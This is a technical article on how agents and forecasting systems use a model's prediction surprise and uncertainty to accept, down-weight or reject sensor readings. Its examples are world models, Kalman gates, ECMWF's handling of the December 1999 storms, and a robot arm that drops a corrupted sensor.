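# Surprise as a trust signal: how agents use a world model's uncertainty to decide which observations to believe

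## Surprise, uncertainty and the decision to trust an observation

A world model uses an agent's past observations and actions to predict what the agent will observe next. The agent might be a robot, a self-driving car or a program that plays a video game, and the model is now usually a neural network trained on recordings of what the agent saw and did. The agent can compare each prediction with the observation that follows. Researchers call the size of the difference surprise, and an agent can use it to decide whether to trust its sensors. For example, a camera frame that looks nothing like the predicted frame may well come from a failing camera. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues named this idea surprise-driven filtering in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (December 2025), but weather services and navigation engineers have thrown out improbable readings on the same principle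 for decades.

But a frame can also look nothing like the prediction because a child has just run into the road. An agent that discards that frame loses the observation it most needs. When prediction and observation disagree, which should the agent believe, and how much can it learn from the size of the disagreement?

### Predicting, observing, updating

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the idea to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived it in 2018 by training a policy (the part of an agent that chooses actions) inside the model's simulations and then transferring it to the real task.

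A single camera frame rarely shows everything that matters, such as the speed of the car ahead or a cyclist who has just gone behind a lorry. The model therefore carries a hidden state, a compact internal summary of the situation. Zidan and colleagues stress that this summary need not reproduce the world in full, only the aspects that make useful prediction and control possible. At each step, the model makes a prediction by rolling the hidden state forward using the latest action. It then corrects the hidden state using the sensors' observation, and the policy acts on the corrected version. Statisticians call the model's belief about the current state before the observation the prior, and the belief after it the posterior.

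In the Dreamer family of agents this loop takes the form of a recurrent state-space model. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it for an agent that planned from camera images. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, use it in DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with one configuration. Write $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. The model then has four parts that bear on surprise:

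$$\text{history:}\quad h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$\text{prior:}\quad p(z_t \mid h_t)$$

$$\text{posterior:}\quad q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

$$\text{decoder:}\quad p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The history $h$ is deterministic, while the state $z$ is drawn at random from a probability distribution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $h$ as carrying memory and $z$ as capturing uncertainty. Experiments by Hafner and colleagues in 2018 showed that good planning needed both. A model with only random transitions has difficulty remembering anything over several steps, and one with only deterministic transitions cannot represent more than one possible future.

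The model computes the prior from the history $h_t$, which does not include $o_t$, and the posterior from both $h_t$ and $o_t$. This matters for trust because any difference between the two distributions comes from the new observation.

DreamerV3 learns partly by shrinking that difference, so it is small on data like the training data. A large difference suggests that the data is out of distribution, meaning unlike what the model trained on. The difference never quite reaches zero, because Hafner and colleagues switch off this part of the training whenever it falls below one nat (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Some surprise is therefore normal, and anyone setting a threshold has to first measure the difference during ordinary operation. These details apply to DreamerV3, not to every Dreamer agent. In September 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented a successor with a new objective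 and architecture in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*.

### Three measures of the gap

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. Filtering observations relies mainly on three measures.

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what it then observed:

$$-\ln p(o_t \mid \text{past observations and actions})$$

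Surprisal measures how improbable an observation was. An event with probability one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and an event with probability one in a thousand has 6.9. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, give the standard objection using darts that hit a board uniformly at random. Every landing point is extremely improbable, so every throw has a high surprisal, but someone who already knows that the darts land uniformly learns nothing from any throw.

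Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changed the model's belief. Its formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and prior, an average log ratio of the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big] = \sum_{z} q(z \mid h_t, o_t)\,\ln\frac{q(z \mid h_t, o_t)}{p(z \mid h_t)}$$

Suppose, to keep it small, that $z$ has only two values, "road clear" and "road blocked", and that the prior puts 90% on clear. A frame that moves this to 80% carries 0.04 nats of Bayesian surprise. A frame that reverses the odds, to 10% clear, carries 1.76. (Modirshanechi and colleagues write the divergence the other way round, with the prior first. It is still zero when nothing changes, but the values otherwise differ.)

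Itti and Baldi proposed this measure as a theory of where people look in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*. They tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips, and 72% of gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average. People apparently treat surprise as a reason to look harder, which makes the measure a slightly awkward basis for a filter that rejects surprising observations. Itti and Baldi also showed how the measure differs from surprisal. Randomly coloured pixels keep producing unpredictable patterns, so surprisal stays high, but Bayesian surprise soon falls because once the viewer decides the pixels are static, new patterns don't change any beliefs.

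Reconstruction error is the squared distance between an observation $o_t$ and the decoder's reconstruction of it $\hat{o}_t$, written $\|o_t - \hat{o}_t\|^2$. It measures how well the model can represent what it has just received. Not every world model has this error. MuZero, a game-playing system that Zidan and colleagues describe, plans without reconstructing observations.

The three are closer relatives than they look. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* writes surprisal as a sum:

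$$-\ln p(o) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[p(s \mid o)\,\|\,p(s)\big]}_{\text{Bayesian surprise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(s \mid o)}\big[-\ln p(o \mid s)\big]}_{\text{what remains unexplained}}$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state. Surprisal is the sum of two parts: how much the observation changes the model's belief, and how poorly the updated belief explains the observation. If the decoder assumes Gaussian noise with fixed variance, the second part is the expected squared reconstruction error, up to scaling and a constant. A recurrent state-space model has only an approximate posterior, so the same sum is an upper bound on surprisal, and training lowers this bound.

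In practice the measures often agree. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) compared squared error with the KL measure on sequences that violate physical expectations and found only slight differences. But the measures can differ in cases that matter. If a car is on an open road and the next frame shows the inside of a familiar garage, the model may reconstruct the garage very well, having seen thousands of such images, even though its belief about where it is must change completely. Bayesian surprise therefore detects images that don't belong at this moment, even when they are familiar enough for reconstruction error to miss them.

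### Uncertainty from the world and uncertainty from ignorance

How surprising an observation must be before an agent should distrust it depends on how uncertain the prediction was. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensor. More training data does not remove it, just as more data would not make a fair die predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more training data can reduce it. For example, a driving model trained only on dry roads can become less uncertain about ice if it is also trained on icy roads.

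Neural networks are much better at the aleatoric kind. A recurrent state-space model learns to spread its prior where the training data branched in several directions, but nothing in the training obliges the prior to spread in situations that the data never contained. The 2018 paper by Hafner and colleagues lists overconfident predictions outside the training distribution among the main difficulties of learned planning. (One remedy is to train several models and take their disagreement as a sign of ignorance.)

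### How a Kalman filter decides

The Kalman filter, which navigation systems typically contain, is the simplest example of a model's uncertainty determining how an observation is used. Cantone and Chirkis (2019), in *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters*, describe its function as estimating the current state of a system from the previous state, a model of the system and measurements with known noise. Hafner and colleagues liken the recurrent state-space model to a "non-linear Kalman filter", so lessons from the Kalman filter apply at least roughly to that model too.

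Take a robot that faces a wall. From its last position and the turns of its wheels, the model predicts that the wall is 10 m away, with a variance of 1 (a standard deviation of 1 m). The rangefinder has a noise variance of 0.25. It returns 14 m. The error is 4 m and its square is 16, and the filter divides this by the variance that it expected the error to have, which is the sum of the model's variance and the sensor's:

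$$d^2 = \frac{(14-10)^2}{1+0.25} = 12.8$$

If the model and sensor both behave as specified, $d^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. A filter that rejects every observation above this threshold has a 95% gate, where a gate is the level of surprise beyond which observations are rejected. The 14 m reading has a $d^2$ far above 3.84, and a correct reading would be that far out only about once in 3,000 times.

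If the model's variance is instead 9, a standard deviation of 3 m, the same reading gives 16/9.25, or 1.73, and passes easily. The wall and the rangefinder are the same in both cases, but a more uncertain model lets a reading fall further from the prediction before the filter rejects it.

Suppose the wheels had slipped and the wall really was 14 m away. The model with a standard deviation of 3 m accepts the reading and moves its estimate to 13.9 m. The overconfident model keeps its estimate of 10 m and rejects the correct reading, an error engineers call a false rejection. Even a well-tuned filter makes some false rejections. At ten readings a second, a 95% gate discards a good reading every two seconds on average. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025) describes a filter for locating moving radio devices and sets the gate at 99%, which reduces false rejections to one in a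 hundred good readings but lets more bad readings through.

The same wall also shows how the three measures behave. If the filter accepts the reading and updates, they come out like this, with surprisal and Bayesian surprise in nats:

| Model variance | Reading | $d^2$ | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise | Reconstruction error (unsquared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 0 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0 m |
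| 1 | 14 m | 12.8 | 7.43 | 5.52 | 0.80 m |
| 9 | 10 m | 0 | 2.03 | 1.32 | 0 m |
| 9 | 14 m | 1.73 | 2.90 | 2.16 | 0.11 m |

A reading of exactly 10 m still produces Bayesian surprise, because it narrows the model's belief without moving it. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) criticizes the measure because the divergence rises even when an observation merely confirms what the model expected. In the last column, the filter reconstructs the 14 m reading to within 0.8 m, although the reading missed the prediction by 4 m, because the update has already moved the estimate to 13.2 m. A model that readily adjusts to observations will also adjust to faulty ones, and the small reconstruction error can then make them look trustworthy.

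A Kalman filter that rejects a correct reading may accept it later, because each time the filter predicts without accepting a reading, its variance grows by an amount the engineer has chosen. If the variance grows by 1 per step, the overconfident filter rejects the 14 m reading three times and accepts it on the fourth. If it grows by only 0.1 per step, the filter rejects the reading thirty times. A learned model has no such setting, and whether its prior widens while it runs without observations depends on what it learned.

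Overconfidence is also hard to detect in a filter that rejects readings. The usual check is to average $d^2$ over many readings, which should give 1 for a single-number sensor. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that this check is misleading once a gate has removed the large values. With a 95% gate, the accepted readings of a perfectly tuned filter average only about 0.76. A filter whose errors have twice the variance it assumes averages about 0.99, so it appears well tuned. The rejection rate reveals the problem, since that filter discards about 17% of good readings instead of 5%.

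### What an agent can do with a suspect reading

An agent can also give the reading less weight instead of fully accepting or rejecting it. If the robot's filter treats the sensor variance as 4 for this one reading, the estimate moves from 10 m to 10.8 m instead of 13.2 m. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* does something similar over longer periods. When the average surprise drifts from its theoretical value, the filter rescales its assumed noise by a factor between one half and two.

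A robot that rejects one of several sensors still has the others. If it has only one camera, its policy still needs an input, so it can replace the rejected frame with its world model's prediction. It is then in predictive mode, acting on its model because it has rejected its observations. This works for a while, but prediction errors compound from step to step with no accepted observation to correct them.

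The remaining option is to act cautiously by slowing down, stopping, or handing control to a person. This takes time, and stopping on a motorway has its own dangers, but it is the only option that doesn't require the agent to decide first whether the model or the sensor is right.

### Three explanations for one number

When the rangefinder returns 14 m but the model predicted 10 m, the observation may be faulty, perhaps because the laser passed through a glass panel and hit something behind it. In that case, the agent should discard the reading. The model may instead be wrong. For example, if it never learned that wheels slip on wet tiles, the robot could be further back than it calculated. The agent should then keep the reading and correct the model. Or the world may have changed, perhaps because someone opened a door and the nearest surface is now further away. The agent should then keep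 the reading and discard its old map.

An agent cannot tell from surprise whether the glass panel, the wet tiles or the open door produced the 14 m reading. Every measure of surprise depends only on the observation and the model's belief, and both are the same in all three cases. So $d^2$ is 12.8 each time, and surprisal and Bayesian surprise are also the same across the three.

To get further, the agent has to ask how probable the reading would be under each explanation and how common each explanation is. Modirshanechi and colleagues set out one such comparison, the Bayes factor surprise. It divides the probability of the observation under a fresh belief, the one an agent would hold just after a change, by its probability under the current belief. Say that after a change the nearest surface could lie anywhere up to 100 m away with equal probability, a density of 0.01 per metre. Under the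 current belief the density at 14 m is about 0.0006. The ratio is 17, so the reading favours a change by 17 to 1. With $S$ for this ratio and $p_c$ for the probability of a change at any step, the probability that a change has occurred is

$$\gamma = \frac{mS}{1+mS}, \qquad m = \frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

and exact Bayesian updating gives weight $\gamma$ to starting afresh and the rest to folding the reading into the old belief. If changes come at one step in a hundred, $\gamma$ is 15%. If they come at one step in ten, it is 65%. The reading and the model's prediction are the same in both cases, and the sensible conclusion flips.

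This comparison still considers only whether the world has changed, and leaves out the possibility of a broken sensor. If a broken rangefinder returns any distance up to 100 m with equal probability, a reading of 14 m is exactly as probable under that fault as it is when the door has opened. The reading is then no evidence for one explanation over the other, and only their base rates can show which is more likely.

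Further readings help somewhat. If the next two are 63 m and 22 m, the sensor is probably at fault, since the distance to a wall doesn't jump like that. If every reading is 14 m, a door may have opened, or the sensor may be stuck at 14 m. The robot can test this by rolling forward 2 m, after which a working sensor should read 12 m and a stuck one will still read 14 m. But slipped wheels and an opened door would both give 12 m, so the robot has to look at something other than this wall to tell them apart.

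### Faults that cause no surprise

A gate that relies on surprise misses some faults. Surprise measures how far an observation departs from what the model expected, so a fault that produces the expected observation causes no surprise, no matter how wrong the observation is.

If the robot is parked in an empty corridor when its video feed freezes, the model predicts another frame of the empty corridor and receives one. The match is closer than usual because the frozen feed lacks the fresh noise that a live camera adds to every frame. Similarly, a rangefinder stuck at 10 m in front of a wall at 10 m gives a $d^2$ of zero every time, whereas a working one should average 1. A lower limit on surprise would catch this, and Wang and colleagues criticise the classical measures for having a threshold on only one side. But engineers already have a harmless explanation for a low average, which is that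 the filter assumes too much noise. If someone then walks into the corridor, the frozen image still shows it empty, and surprise doesn't rise until the robot moves and the image stays the same.

Slow drift is the other classic case. If the robot stands still 10 m from the wall, with a model variance of 1 before each reading, and the rangefinder's output rises by 0.1 m per reading, the filter follows the drift. Its prediction lags the sensor by only 0.125 m, which adds about 0.01 to a $d^2$ that averages 1 without drift. After forty readings the sensor shows 14 m and the filter's estimate is nearly the same, though the filter would have rejected a single jump to 14 m.

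The obvious defence is to add up the evidence over time. MITRE's patent *Systems and Methods for fault detection in Kalman filter estimation* (2025) describes monitors that accumulate a surprise statistic over different lengths of time and compare each total with a threshold. How well this works again depends on the model's confidence. In the parked robot's filter, ordinary noise is about nine times as large as the lag, so the average error would need some 700 readings to stand out clearly, and by then the sensor would be 70 m off. A filter with a variance of 0.05, which treats the wall as nearly certain to stay put, would expose the same drift within about twenty readings. But it would also reject any genuine jump of more than 1.07 m, whereas the looser filter accepts jumps of up to 2.19 m.

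## Weather forecasting: rejecting readings that contradict the forecast

Weather services choose between a tight gate and a loose one millions of times a day. A barometer that reads far below the forecast may be faulty, or it may be the first instrument to register a storm that the forecast missed. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used a tight gate until 2009. In December 1999, that gate rejected correct readings from two storms that crossed France.

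### Merging a forecast with new readings

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the present atmosphere, which meteorologists call the analysis. Readings from stations, ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave too many gaps to produce this estimate alone. ECMWF therefore takes a short-range forecast, started from the previous analysis 6 to 12 hours earlier, and corrects it with the new readings. In Bayesian terms, the short-range forecast is the prior and the new analysis is the posterior.

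For the pressure at a single place, write $x_b$ for the forecast, $y$ for the reading, and $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$ for the standard deviations of their errors. The analysis is the value of $x$ that minimises a cost:

$$J(x) = \frac{(x-x_b)^2}{2\sigma_b^2} + \frac{(y-x)^2}{2\sigma_o^2}$$

The minimum lies between the forecast and the reading, at the same point a Kalman filter would give. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation Cy50r1 Part II* (2026) describes the full version, in which $x$ is the state of the whole atmosphere and matrices of error statistics replace the two variances. The matrices spread each correction, so a low reading at one station also lowers the estimated pressure around it and changes the estimated wind. ECMWF uses a method called 4D-Var to fit twelve hours of readings at once, comparing each with the forecast for the time it was taken.

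A squared penalty is risky when a reading is badly wrong, because the reading pulls harder the further away it is. ECMWF therefore removes suspect readings first, as *Data usage and quality control* (2011) describes. The software discards duplicates, reports from ships on impossible routes, and balloon soundings whose pressures and temperatures are physically inconsistent. It thins out dense data and drops stations on a blacklist, which ECMWF revises monthly by comparing each station's readings with the forecast. It then runs the first-guess check ("first guess" is another name for the short-range forecast), which works like the Kalman gate but is much wider, at five or six standard deviations of the combined error. If the errors were Gaussian, a gate at six standard deviations would reject about one good reading in 500 million.

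Two sources give different values for the old limit on surface pressure. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, put it at about 4 hPa. They give errors of about 0.5 hPa each for the forecast and an automatic barometer, which combine to 0.7 hPa, and six times that is 4.2 hPa. Tavolato and Isaksen (2010), in the newsletter article *Huber norm quality control in the IFS*, put the limit at about 6 hPa. Neither text explains the difference. The most likely reason is that the limit was never a fixed number of hPa, since it depends on the errors that ECMWF assumes for each instrument and each forecast. The 2014 memorandum lists approximate limits from late 2008 of 2.6 hPa for land stations, 2.8 for ships, 3.6 for buoys and 10 for airports. A limit of five standard deviations would equal 6 hPa if the combined error were 1.2 hPa.

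### Two storms in December 1999

The first storm, Lothar, reached the French coast on the morning of 26 December. *Three extreme storms over Europe in December 1999* (Ulbrich, Fink and colleagues, 2001) reports that the pressure at Rouen in Normandy fell by almost 26 hPa in three hours, then rose by 28 hPa in the next three. At that rate, a forecast that had the storm and its track right but ran half an hour late would have been wrong by about 4 hPa at Rouen. According to a personal communication cited in the paper, ECMWF's automatic checks rejected the 06 GMT observations from Rouen, along with several other observations of extreme pressure changes and winds. Lothar, its successor Martin and an earlier storm over Denmark together killed more than 130 people.

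The gate's rejections explain only a small part of what went wrong with Lothar. Tavolato and Isaksen compared new experiments with ERA-Interim, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather using a 2006 version of its software. With the old checks, the lowest pressure in the analysis for 06 UTC was 978.0 hPa, while the lowest reading was 962.4 hPa. Letting in the rejected readings with reduced weight lowered the analysis to 976.9 hPa. Doubling the resolution as well lowered it to 974.3 hPa, still about 12 hPa too high. Part of the problem was that the model's grid was too coarse to represent such a small storm.

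Martin, a day later, is a better example of how rejecting correct readings can harm an analysis. In ERA-Interim, the first-guess check rejected most of the pressure readings near the storm's centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa, although a hand analysis showed that every French reading was correct. The ERA-Interim analysis put the storm too far east. When Tavolato and Isaksen included the readings, the centre moved west, in good agreement with the stations, and became much deeper.

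The French weather service, Météo-France, had the same problem. It forecast Lothar well but had mixed success with Martin. Geleyn, Banciu and colleagues, in *The operational 4D-Var data assimilation system of Meteo-France*, traced part of the failure to excessive first-guess rejection, which began once the model's low had drifted from the real one by a distance comparable to the storm's small radius.

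### How a wrong forecast keeps out its own correction

Suppose the forecast puts a small, deepening low 100 km too far east. Stations under the real centre read 12 hPa below the forecast, so a check that rejects readings more than 4 hPa from the forecast discards them. Stations at the edge of the storm pass because the real and forecast pressures are similar there, but their readings give little information about where the centre is. The analysis therefore leaves the low roughly where the forecast put it.

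The next forecast starts from that analysis, so its low is again too far east. The real storm has deepened in the meantime, and the stations under it now read 18 hPa below the forecast, so the gate rejects their readings by a wider margin. Each rejection is reasonable if the forecast is as accurate as the system assumes, but the readings that would show the error never reach the analysis. The Kalman filter in the wall example eventually accepted the readings because its variance grew while it was rejecting them. A weather system with fixed estimates of forecast error can't recover this way.

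At Météo-France the loop ended when the storm moved over land, where readings from the dense network of stations corrected the analysis. A rerun with 4D-Var, which Météo-France adopted in June 2000, avoided most of the trouble and greatly improved the forecast of Martin. The older method, 3D-Var, did not follow the storm continuously through the readings. But 4D-Var does not fully solve the problem. ECMWF was already using it in December 1999, and when Geleyn and colleagues started their own model from ECMWF's analyses, the forecasts of Martin were as poor as those from their old system.

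The damage can also appear far from the rejected readings. In June 2008, several forecasting models produced exceptionally bad five-day forecasts for Europe. Tavolato and Isaksen linked ECMWF's failure to balloon and aircraft readings from about 12 km above North America, most of which had fallen just outside the gate. When they accepted these readings, the five-day forecast improved drastically.

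### The Huber norm

On 8 September 2009 ECMWF widened the gate for most conventional instruments from about five standard deviations to about fifteen. It could do this safely because it also changed the cost of disagreeing with a reading. The new cost follows the Huber norm, which the statistician Peter Huber developed in the 1960s. Write $u$ for the difference between reading and analysis, divided by the reading's error $\sigma_o$. Then

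$$J_o(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 & |u| \le c \\[4pt] c|u| - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 & |u| > c \end{cases}$$

The penalty is the usual quadratic up to the transition point $c$ and linear beyond it. Its slope determines how strongly a reading influences the analysis, so the influence grows up to $c$ and then stays constant however far out the reading is.

Consider a reading six standard deviations out. Under a Gaussian cost it has full weight and pulls with a force of 6. A hard gate at five standard deviations gives it no weight at all. With a Huber norm and a transition point of 2 it pulls with a force of 2, one third of the Gaussian pull. Tavolato and Isaksen define weight a little differently, as the ratio of the two costs instead of the two slopes, and by that definition the same reading has a weight of 10/18, or 0.56. (Their weights for individual stations use this definition, including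 the minimum of 16% that they report for Martin.)

ECMWF's previous method applied a second check after the gate. It assumed that a small fraction of readings were gross errors unrelated to the weather, so a reading's weight dropped abruptly from one to almost zero as its distance from the analysis increased. A reading that narrowly passed the gate could therefore still have almost no influence.

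The practical advantage of the Huber norm is that readings which support one another can overcome the forecast. Take a forecast and barometers that each have an error of 0.5 hPa, with a transition point of 2, and suppose that some neighbouring stations all read 6 hPa below the forecast. If they are close enough together for the forecast error to be the same at each, the analysis falls by these amounts:

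| Stations in agreement | Old gate (4.2 hPa) | Gaussian cost, no gate | Huber norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 hPa | 3.0 hPa | 1.0 hPa |
| 3 | 0 hPa | 4.5 hPa | 3.0 hPa |
| 5 | 0 hPa | 5.0 hPa | 5.0 hPa |

A single faulty barometer does limited harm, but five stations that agree bring the analysis close enough to their readings that all five regain full weight. The old gate checks each station separately, so the number that agree makes no difference.

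### What the errors looked like

The case for the Huber norm rests on 18 months of differences between readings and forecasts, with nearly 29 million surface pressure readings from northern land stations alone. Tavolato and Isaksen found that for most instruments the differences were close to Gaussian out to about two standard deviations. From there to about nine, their frequency fell roughly exponentially, far more slowly than a Gaussian curve. Gross errors unrelated to the weather would have produced a flat tail, with large differences about as common as moderate ones, but the data showed hardly any sign of one.

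The exceptions had specific causes. From March to May 2007, Chinese aircraft reported temperatures above freezing with a minus sign, which produced an almost flat tail. Stations in Alpine valleys produced a hump between five and ten standard deviations because the model's smoothed terrain is higher than the real valley floor. Tavolato and Isaksen suggest that isolated blunders, such as swapped digits, have become rare because of automation. When an automatic station fails, all its readings tend to be wrong, and the blacklist can exclude it.

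The best-fitting transition points were mostly below 2: about 1.0 for northern land pressure, 0.7 to 0.8 for southern land pressure, 1.3 for aircraft winds and only 0.1 for ship pressure readings. At a transition point of 1, a reading six standard deviations out has one sixth of the pull it would have under a Gaussian, so real outliers often count for less than in the example above. ECMWF also cut the assumed instrument errors to about 80% of their old values on average, because they now had to describe only the middle of each distribution.

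Tavolato and Isaksen acknowledge a gap in this argument. The difference between a reading and a forecast contains the errors of both, so a long tail in the differences might come from bad instruments or bad forecasts. They attribute the whole tail to the readings because they assume that forecast errors are Gaussian, and the storms are a reason to doubt that. I don't read the fit as evidence about barometers in particular, but it does undermine the old assumption that a reading far from the forecast contains no information about the weather.

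### The effect on analyses and forecasts

Over six weeks in late 2008, ECMWF received 5.4 million pressure readings from land stations. The old check rejected 0.58% of them, about 31,000. If the errors had been Gaussian, only about three readings would have fallen outside a gate of five standard deviations. The wider gate reduced the share rejected to 0.19%. Many of the newly accepted readings had little influence, since the share with a weight below 25% rose from 0.11% to 0.42%.

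In a three-month test, Tavolato and Isaksen found that the new method brought a small average improvement over Europe and the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, and no change in the southern hemisphere. The large gains came in rare events such as hurricanes Ike and Bill, where the analyses had deeper centres, closer to the measured pressures. Tavolato and Isaksen chose such cases because they expected the method to matter most there, so the cases don't show how often it helps.

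The wider gate also let in faulty pressure readings. In a development test run covering December 1999, an isolated Antarctic station's readings were wrong by a nearly constant 18 hPa, probably because its listed altitude was wrong. The check rejected almost all of them for about a week, until their difference from the forecast shrank slightly and a few passed. Each had a small weight, but the station reported every hour, and the cost function treats a dozen readings with the same fault much like readings from a dozen stations that agree. The analysis moved towards the readings, which brought the next forecast closer to them, so more of them passed.

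After a few cycles the forecast had moved about 8 hPa towards the faulty station. A separate scheme for correcting biased stations then removed the remaining 9 hPa, which left the analysis 9 hPa too low. The scheme had not acted earlier because it ignored differences above 15 hPa. With that limit raised to 25 hPa, it removed 17 hPa of the error and the forecast stayed where it was. Tavolato and Isaksen noticed the problem only because they had a control run for comparison.

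### Widening the gate where the forecast is uncertain

A forecasting system can also widen the gate only where its forecast is likely to be wrong. Since May 2011 ECMWF has estimated part of its forecast error from an ensemble, a set of parallel analyses and forecasts with slightly different inputs. Where the members disagree, as they often do near the centre of a cyclone, the estimated error rises. If $\sigma_b$ goes from 0.5 to 3 hPa while the barometer's error stays at 0.5, a gate at six standard deviations widens from 4.2 to 18 hPa. The readings that pass also have more influence, because the forecast gets less weight. But if every member misses the storm, the gate stays narrow because the members don't disagree enough to raise the estimated error.

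COSMO, a consortium of European weather services, used a simpler method for surface pressure. Its revised threshold widens with the pressure change the station itself has reported over the past three hours. A station like Rouen would get a much wider threshold, but so would a barometer with a sudden fault.

ECMWF has since changed when the check happens. *IFS Documentation Cy50r1 Part I* (2026) describes the version that went into operation on 12 May 2026. Its default limits are still six standard deviations for surface pressure and five for wind and temperature, though a settings file can change them. The system produces its analysis in several rounds and now repeats the check in each round against the latest corrected forecast. A reading that fails at first can therefore pass later, once its neighbours have moved the analysis towards it. This weakens the loop, provided that some of those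 neighbours passed earlier.

Comparing many stations also helps show whether the forecast or the instruments are at fault. Dahoui (2014), in *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF*, describes an alarm system that treats widespread disagreement as a likely sign of trouble in the model or in the merging process. This kind of trouble occurred in 2010 and 2011, when ECMWF's system intermittently rejected pressure readings all over Europe even though the barometers were fine. Two stages of the software used different time steps, so they handled atmospheric waves differently, and the analysis fit the readings worse than the original forecast did. ECMWF now triggers an alarm whenever that happens.

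### Learned systems without a first-guess check

Some newer systems don't use the short-range forecast that the first-guess check depends on. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes how Aardvark Weather uses one neural network to turn satellite, station, ship and balloon readings directly into an analysis, and a second to produce a forecast from it. ECMWF's GraphDOP also forecasts from observations. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) contrasts both systems with the traditional, hand-designed sequence of steps. Without a prior forecast, a first-guess check has nothing to compare a reading with. Unless the designers filter the data beforehand, the network has to learn from its training data which readings deserve less weight.

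Opinions differ on how well such systems now perform. Microsoft's *Huracan* (2025) combines a learned ensemble analysis with a learned forecast model, and it uses only observations to reach accuracy comparable with that of ECMWF's ensemble. But *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes a significant gap between end-to-end systems and operational forecasts. Average accuracy is also a weak test of how a system treats outliers, because ECMWF's 2009 change barely moved the average scores but made a large difference to the analysis of storm Martin.

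## A robot arm that detects and drops a corrupted sensor

A robot arm rarely has two sensors of the same kind, so it has to check different kinds against each other, such as a camera against a force sensor. Lee, Tan and colleagues (2020) built an early learned system that does this, the Crossmodal Compensation Model, described in *Detect, Reject, Correct*. It finds the sensor whose data looks most abnormal, discards that data, and recomputes the hidden state from the other sensors.

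Lee and colleagues tested the model on a simulated arm that pushes a square peg into a hole with 1 mm of clearance. The arm receives a colour image, a depth image (the distance to each point in view), force readings from a sensor at its wrist, and readings of its own position and velocity.

### Combining the sensors

Each sensor has its own encoder, a neural network that turns the latest data into a Gaussian distribution over the hidden state. The model multiplies these Gaussians together, a method called product of experts. Wu and Goodman (2018), in *Multimodal Generative Models for Scalable Weakly-Supervised Learning*, derive it from Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the sensors' readings are independent of one another once the hidden state is known. If expert $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the product has

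$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

A fixed prior counts as one more expert. Suppose the prior for one number in the hidden state has mean 0 and variance 1. The colour and depth encoders both give a mean of 2 with variance 0.25, and the force and position encoders both give a mean of 2 with variance 1. The fused mean is 1.82. If a corrupted depth image moves the depth encoder's mean to −3, the fused mean falls to 0. Dropping the depth encoder brings the fused mean back to 1.71, close to the original value, and raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.14.

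The Kalman filter weights its inputs in the same way, but an engineer sets the sensor's noise variance. Here each encoder produces its own variance, and the formula gives no protection if that variance stays small when the sensor is corrupted. The formula does make a sensor easy to remove, since the model only has to leave one term out of each sum. A design with a separate encoder for every combination of four sensors would need 16 encoders.

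### Finding the sensor to drop

Decoders reconstruct the colour image, the depth image and the force readings from the fused hidden state. The model compares each reconstruction error with a threshold. Because every reconstruction uses data from all the sensors, a corrupted depth image can also spoil the reconstruction of the colour image, and both errors may then exceed their thresholds. In that case, the model drops the sensor whose error is the most standard deviations from that sensor's average error in training.

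Lee and colleagues corrupted images by adding black boxes, rotating them or changing the lighting, and corrupted force readings by adding noise or setting them to zero. They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted input has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 1.00 for depth, 0.98 for colour images and 0.97 for force.

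### Training the model to do without a sensor

Detecting a corrupted sensor helps little if the policy can't act on the remaining ones. The policy is trained with all sensors working, so the hidden state needs to stay similar when one is missing. Multiplying the experts' Gaussians doesn't guarantee this. If all variances are equal, two experts with means of 0 and 4 have the same product as two experts that both have a mean of 2. A model trained only on complete data could learn either pair, but with the first pair, losing one expert shifts the mean from 2 to 0 or 4. Wu and Goodman therefore also train on random subsets of the inputs.

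Lee and colleagues go further. At each training step they drop the colour image, the depth image or the force reading, compute the hidden state $z'$ without it, and penalise its distance from the full state $z$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathrm{ELBO} + \|z - z'\|_2^2$$

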